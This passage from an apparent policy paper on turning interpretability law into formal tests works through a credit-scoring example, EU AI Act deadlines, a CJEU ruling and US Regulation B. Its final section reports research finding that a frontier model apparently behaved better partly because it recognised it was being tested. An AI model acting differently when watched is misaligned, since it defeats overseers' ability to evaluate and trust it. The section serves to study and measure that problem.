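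CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes a plan to tie the start of these requirements to the standards. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or by December 2027 at the latest. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late. Developers would then have to decide for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" means and defend their decision to the authorities.

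Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the criticism of the delay also applies to interpretability, because postponing the deadline does not give developers a way to measure it.

The amendment could also lead to different tests in different industries. The Commission will be able to limit how far the AI Act applies where a sector's own law has similar requirements for AI, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Different tests would fit Rudin's view that interpretability is specific to each domain. They would also be compatible with the symmetry definition, since regulators could choose different premises for each sector.

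In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided a data protection case (C-203/22) in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to their data. It also ruled that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

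Under this ruling, formal transparency does not guarantee compliance. A complete formula is perfectly faithful to the model, and an expert could use it to predict every output, but it can still fail the legal test because the person entitled to the explanation may not be able to use it.

Safety standards rely more on process. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to document who needs explanations, what each group needs, and which methods meet those needs. Pilots should get information they can understand in time to act on it. A few of the agency's objectives are closer to measurable properties, such as monitoring whether the system's inputs stay within the range it was designed for. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes methods for meeting different groups' objectives at each stage of a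 system's life, but does not set a score that a model has to reach.

### From a legal clause to a test

A credit model illustrates how one of these purposes might become a formal test. Suppose a bank gives each applicant points for income, debts, missed payments over the past two years and time in their current job. It adds up the points and approves the loan if the total is 60 or more. An applicant who has missed three payments scores 43, and the bank refuses the loan.

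The applicant is entitled to understand how the model used their data. Here is one way to get from that right to a test:

| Step | In this example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | The applicant gets an intelligible explanation of how the model used their data | Law |
| Premise | Applicants expect that missing a payment never helps | Research on applicants and legal judgement |
| Condition | With everything else fixed, another missed payment never raises the score | Mathematics, given the premise |
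| Measurement | How far the points depart from this condition | Mathematics, once someone chooses a scale |
| Threshold | The largest departure that is acceptable | Legal judgement |
| Evidence | A proof about the model and a test of whether applicants understand the explanation | Mathematics and experiment |

The condition is a form of monotonicity. If s is the score, m is the number of missed payments and r stands for everything else about the applicant, it requires that s(m + 1, r) ≤ s(m, r) for all m and r. Suppose the model gives these points:

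| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 30 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Lowest points so far | 30 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The model breaks the condition because four missed payments earn 2 more points than three. This could happen if very few people in the training data had missed exactly four payments and most of those few repaid their loans.

The bank needs only five comparisons to check the condition for every possible applicant. The model adds up separate points for each input, so the points for income, debts and job are the same on both sides of each comparison and cancel out. If those three inputs had 50, 40 and 20 possible values, there would be 40,000 combinations, and checking each one separately would take 200,000 comparisons.

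The SIM's list of function classes covers linear, even, sparse and piecewise-constant functions but not monotonic ones. Monotonicity can be added. The SIM defines a class by a transformation that leaves every function in the class unchanged. For monotonicity, the transformation can replace each number of points with the lowest so far, as in the bottom row of the table. This leaves the points unchanged exactly when they never rise. The difference between the two rows shows where the model breaks the condition and by how much.

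### Choosing a threshold

The rows differ by 2 points at four missed payments and are identical elsewhere. The violation score could be the largest difference (2), the average over the six columns (about 0.33), or the average over applicants (0.002 if one applicant in 1,000 has missed exactly four payments).

All three scores are zero when the model meets the condition, but they can lead to different verdicts when it does not. With a limit of 0.1, the model would fail on the first two measures but pass on the third, the average over applicants. A limit is therefore ambiguous unless the regulator also specifies the measure.

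The regulator also needs to know what harm the violation does. Joshi and colleagues object that the symmetry framework does not make clear how violations lead to failures, but we can work it out for this simple model. The extra 2 points change the decision only for people who have missed three payments and have 49 or 50 points from everything else. The bank refuses these applicants, who total 58 or 59 points, but would have approved them if they had missed a fourth payment. An honest explanation would have to include this absurd fact if an applicant asked about it.

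In this case the bank has little reason to keep the violation, since it could give 9 points for both three and four missed payments. The choice is harder if correcting a violation would make the model less accurate, because the bank could then refuse more people who would have repaid. Mathematics can help the regulator estimate the size of each effect, but it can't determine how to weigh a confusing rule against a wrong refusal.

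Barbiero and colleagues treated interpretability as a matter of degree in 2025 and as pass-or-fail in 2026. Both approaches still need a legal threshold, because a court or regulator usually has to decide whether the bank complied rather than how close it came.

### Proofs for more complicated models

A neural network may not have a separate list of points for each input. The effect of another missed payment could depend on the applicant's income and debts, so comparing six numbers would no longer be enough. The bank could test randomly chosen applicants, but any violations it missed might all affect people with unusual finances.

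The alternative is to design the network so that it cannot break the condition. Suppose every weight is zero or positive, and every neuron's output never falls when its input rises. Raising any of the network's inputs can then never lower its output. If the developers enter the number of missed payments with a minus sign, another missed payment lowers that input and cannot raise the score. This proof holds for every applicant, including those unlike anyone in the training data. Barbiero and colleagues mention monotonic networks as an example of building a constraint into a model's structure.

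*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* comes closer to the requirements of a real industry. Its model has a separate small network for each factor, such as the driver's age, and for each pair of factors it combines. An actuary can therefore plot exactly how each factor or pair affects the price. Developers can add requirements by restricting the architecture or penalizing violations during training, but, as with the SIM, penalties don't guarantee that the model meets the requirements.

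The paper treats monotonicity and smoothness as practical requirements that a pricing model should meet in addition to being interpretable, whereas Barbiero and colleagues treat monotonicity as part of interpretability for some users. A proof of monotonicity would be the same on either view, but people would draw different conclusions from it. On the insurers' view, it shows that prices move in a sensible direction, but someone still has to show that the model is understandable.

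Neither kind of proof covers what the inputs mean. A payment that is three days late might count as missed in the bank's records but not to the applicant, who might also dispute owing the money. The model could then pass the monotonicity test while the explanation "you missed three payments" misleads the applicant. In the SIM's terms, the model violates concept order, but a lawyer may have to decide whose meaning of "missed payment" is correct before anyone can measure the violation.

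### Who the user is

The same credit model has several users under the law: the bank (Article 13), the staff who oversee the model (Article 14), the applicant (Article 86), and a regulator examining the technical documentation.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. The bank could therefore train its staff and test them afterwards to justify the premise that they can add up four numbers and read a graph. It cannot require loan applicants to take a course, so for Article 86 it has to start from what ordinary applicants understand.

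The applicant may not need to understand the whole model. With no missed payments, the applicant in the example would have scored 30 points for that factor instead of 9, raising the total from 43 to 64. With one missed payment, the total would have been only 56. The bank could therefore write: "We would have approved your loan if you had missed no payments in the past two years." It can check this statement by changing one value and running the model again.

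This explanation seems close to what the Court of Justice had in mind. It would be true even if the model still gave 2 extra points for a fourth missed payment. A model can therefore fail a formal condition and still explain one decision clearly. Whether the law should allow such a model is a separate question from whether this applicant got an adequate explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit

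US law comes closest to giving a formula. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says the reasons must relate to factors the lender scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

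The commentary even describes methods for choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed. Another is to compare them with the average among all applicants. Here are both calculations for the applicant who scored 43:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
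|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 17 | 2 | 21 | 6 |
| Debts | 8 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 9 | 22 | 13 | 20 | 11 |
| Time in job | 11 | 10 | None | 12 | 1 |

Missed payments are the main reason by either method. But if the bank gives two reasons, its choice of method determines whether the second is debts or income. The commentary allows both methods, and others that give substantially similar results. So even a precise rule may allow more than one acceptable explanation, though an auditor can at least recalculate each one.

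The calculation is easy because every factor has its own points. If missed payments count more heavily against people with large debts, some of the lost points result from the two factors together, and the bank would need another rule to divide those points between them. Attribution methods such as SHAP provide such a rule, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the resulting shares can fail to show whether changing a factor would improve the score.

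The requirement to disclose the factors that the lender actually scored resembles the SIM's condition that the output should depend only on shared concepts. Suppose a credit model has a residual that takes the applicant's address as input. The residual might cause a refusal because of the neighbourhood, which the four named factors would not reveal. A bottleneck without a residual rules this out, unless the encoder uses the address to compute one of the named concepts. This SIM condition probably has the clearest legal use, because it concerns whether the list of reasons is complete.

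However, a lender can satisfy Regulation B even if the applicant understands little about the decision. According to the commentary, the notice does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant might guess that, but would be less likely to guess how an unfamiliar factor counted against them.

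### Repeatable audits and paper compliance

The best argument for formal conditions in regulation is that different auditors can repeat the test. If the bank and the regulator agree on the premises, the measure and the threshold, they should get the same result for the same model. They can repeat the test each time the bank retrains it. A computer would need almost no time to make the five comparisons for missed payments, whereas a user study might take weeks.

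A formal test also makes some disagreements easier to resolve, because it gives critics more to examine than a bank's claim that its model is "transparent". The bank's test, for example, assumes that applicants can reason about four factors at once, and a consumer group that doubts this can ask for evidence.

But a bank could meet every formal condition while its applicants understand nothing. It might send them four tables of points, each monotone and complete, with instructions for adding them up. Slack et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. both found that people make mistakes even when they can see a simple linear model. An auditor who checked only the equations would not discover that the applicants didn't understand them.

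Harmonised standards could increase this risk. If authorities presume that a model complies with the law once it passes a formal test, the bank has less reason to find out whether people understand the model. A standard could reduce the risk by also requiring evidence from users. For example, the bank could show refused applicants their explanations and ask them whether certain changes would have altered the decision.

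In safety work, formal conditions may be more useful as part of a larger argument. An aviation developer might prove that a warning always appears when the inputs leave the permitted range, then test whether pilots notice it and respond correctly, which the proof cannot establish. The proof would cover situations too rare or dangerous to test with people.

### Limits on what regulators can demand

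Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that some combinations of requirements cannot be met. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original, and measures the complexity of each model by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different answer from the model for at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would be a shorter program for the same function, which contradicts the assumption that the model needs a long one.

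Some large networks can still be explained exactly. The million-parameter network that only computes the difference between two switches, for example, has a very short program. The theorem applies to models whose behaviour is complicated, and having many parameters does not guarantee that. It also cannot serve as a routine legal test, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every function.

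Rao also proves that no system of regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. A regulator could restrict capabilities by requiring simple models for important decisions, as Rudin recommends for courts and hospitals, or it could accept approximate explanations and limit how often they may be wrong.

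The result matters less for explaining a single decision. Rao finds that an explanation covering a small region of inputs can be much simpler than one covering the whole model. For example, the statement that an applicant needed a clean payment record is short and exactly true, even if the full model is very complicated. Article 86 and the Court's ruling are therefore easier to satisfy than a requirement that a bank's staff understand everything the model might do.

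### Interpretability in laboratories' safety reports

Developers of the most capable AI models also use interpretability as evidence of safety. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic investigated whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with this recognition and repeated some of the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Anthropic used the result alongside other evidence but set no numerical pass mark for it.

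The main safety frameworks of that year also did not specify how well researchers must understand a model's internal workings before its release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

A pass mark would be hard to choose, but the credit example suggests that it would need a baseline for comparison. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and in 3% after researchers suppress the features it uses to recognise tests. If suppressing random features instead raises the rate to 2%, only half of the original increase seems to be connected with recognising tests. The laboratory would still have to decide, before seeing the results, how much misbehaviour is acceptable for the model's intended use.
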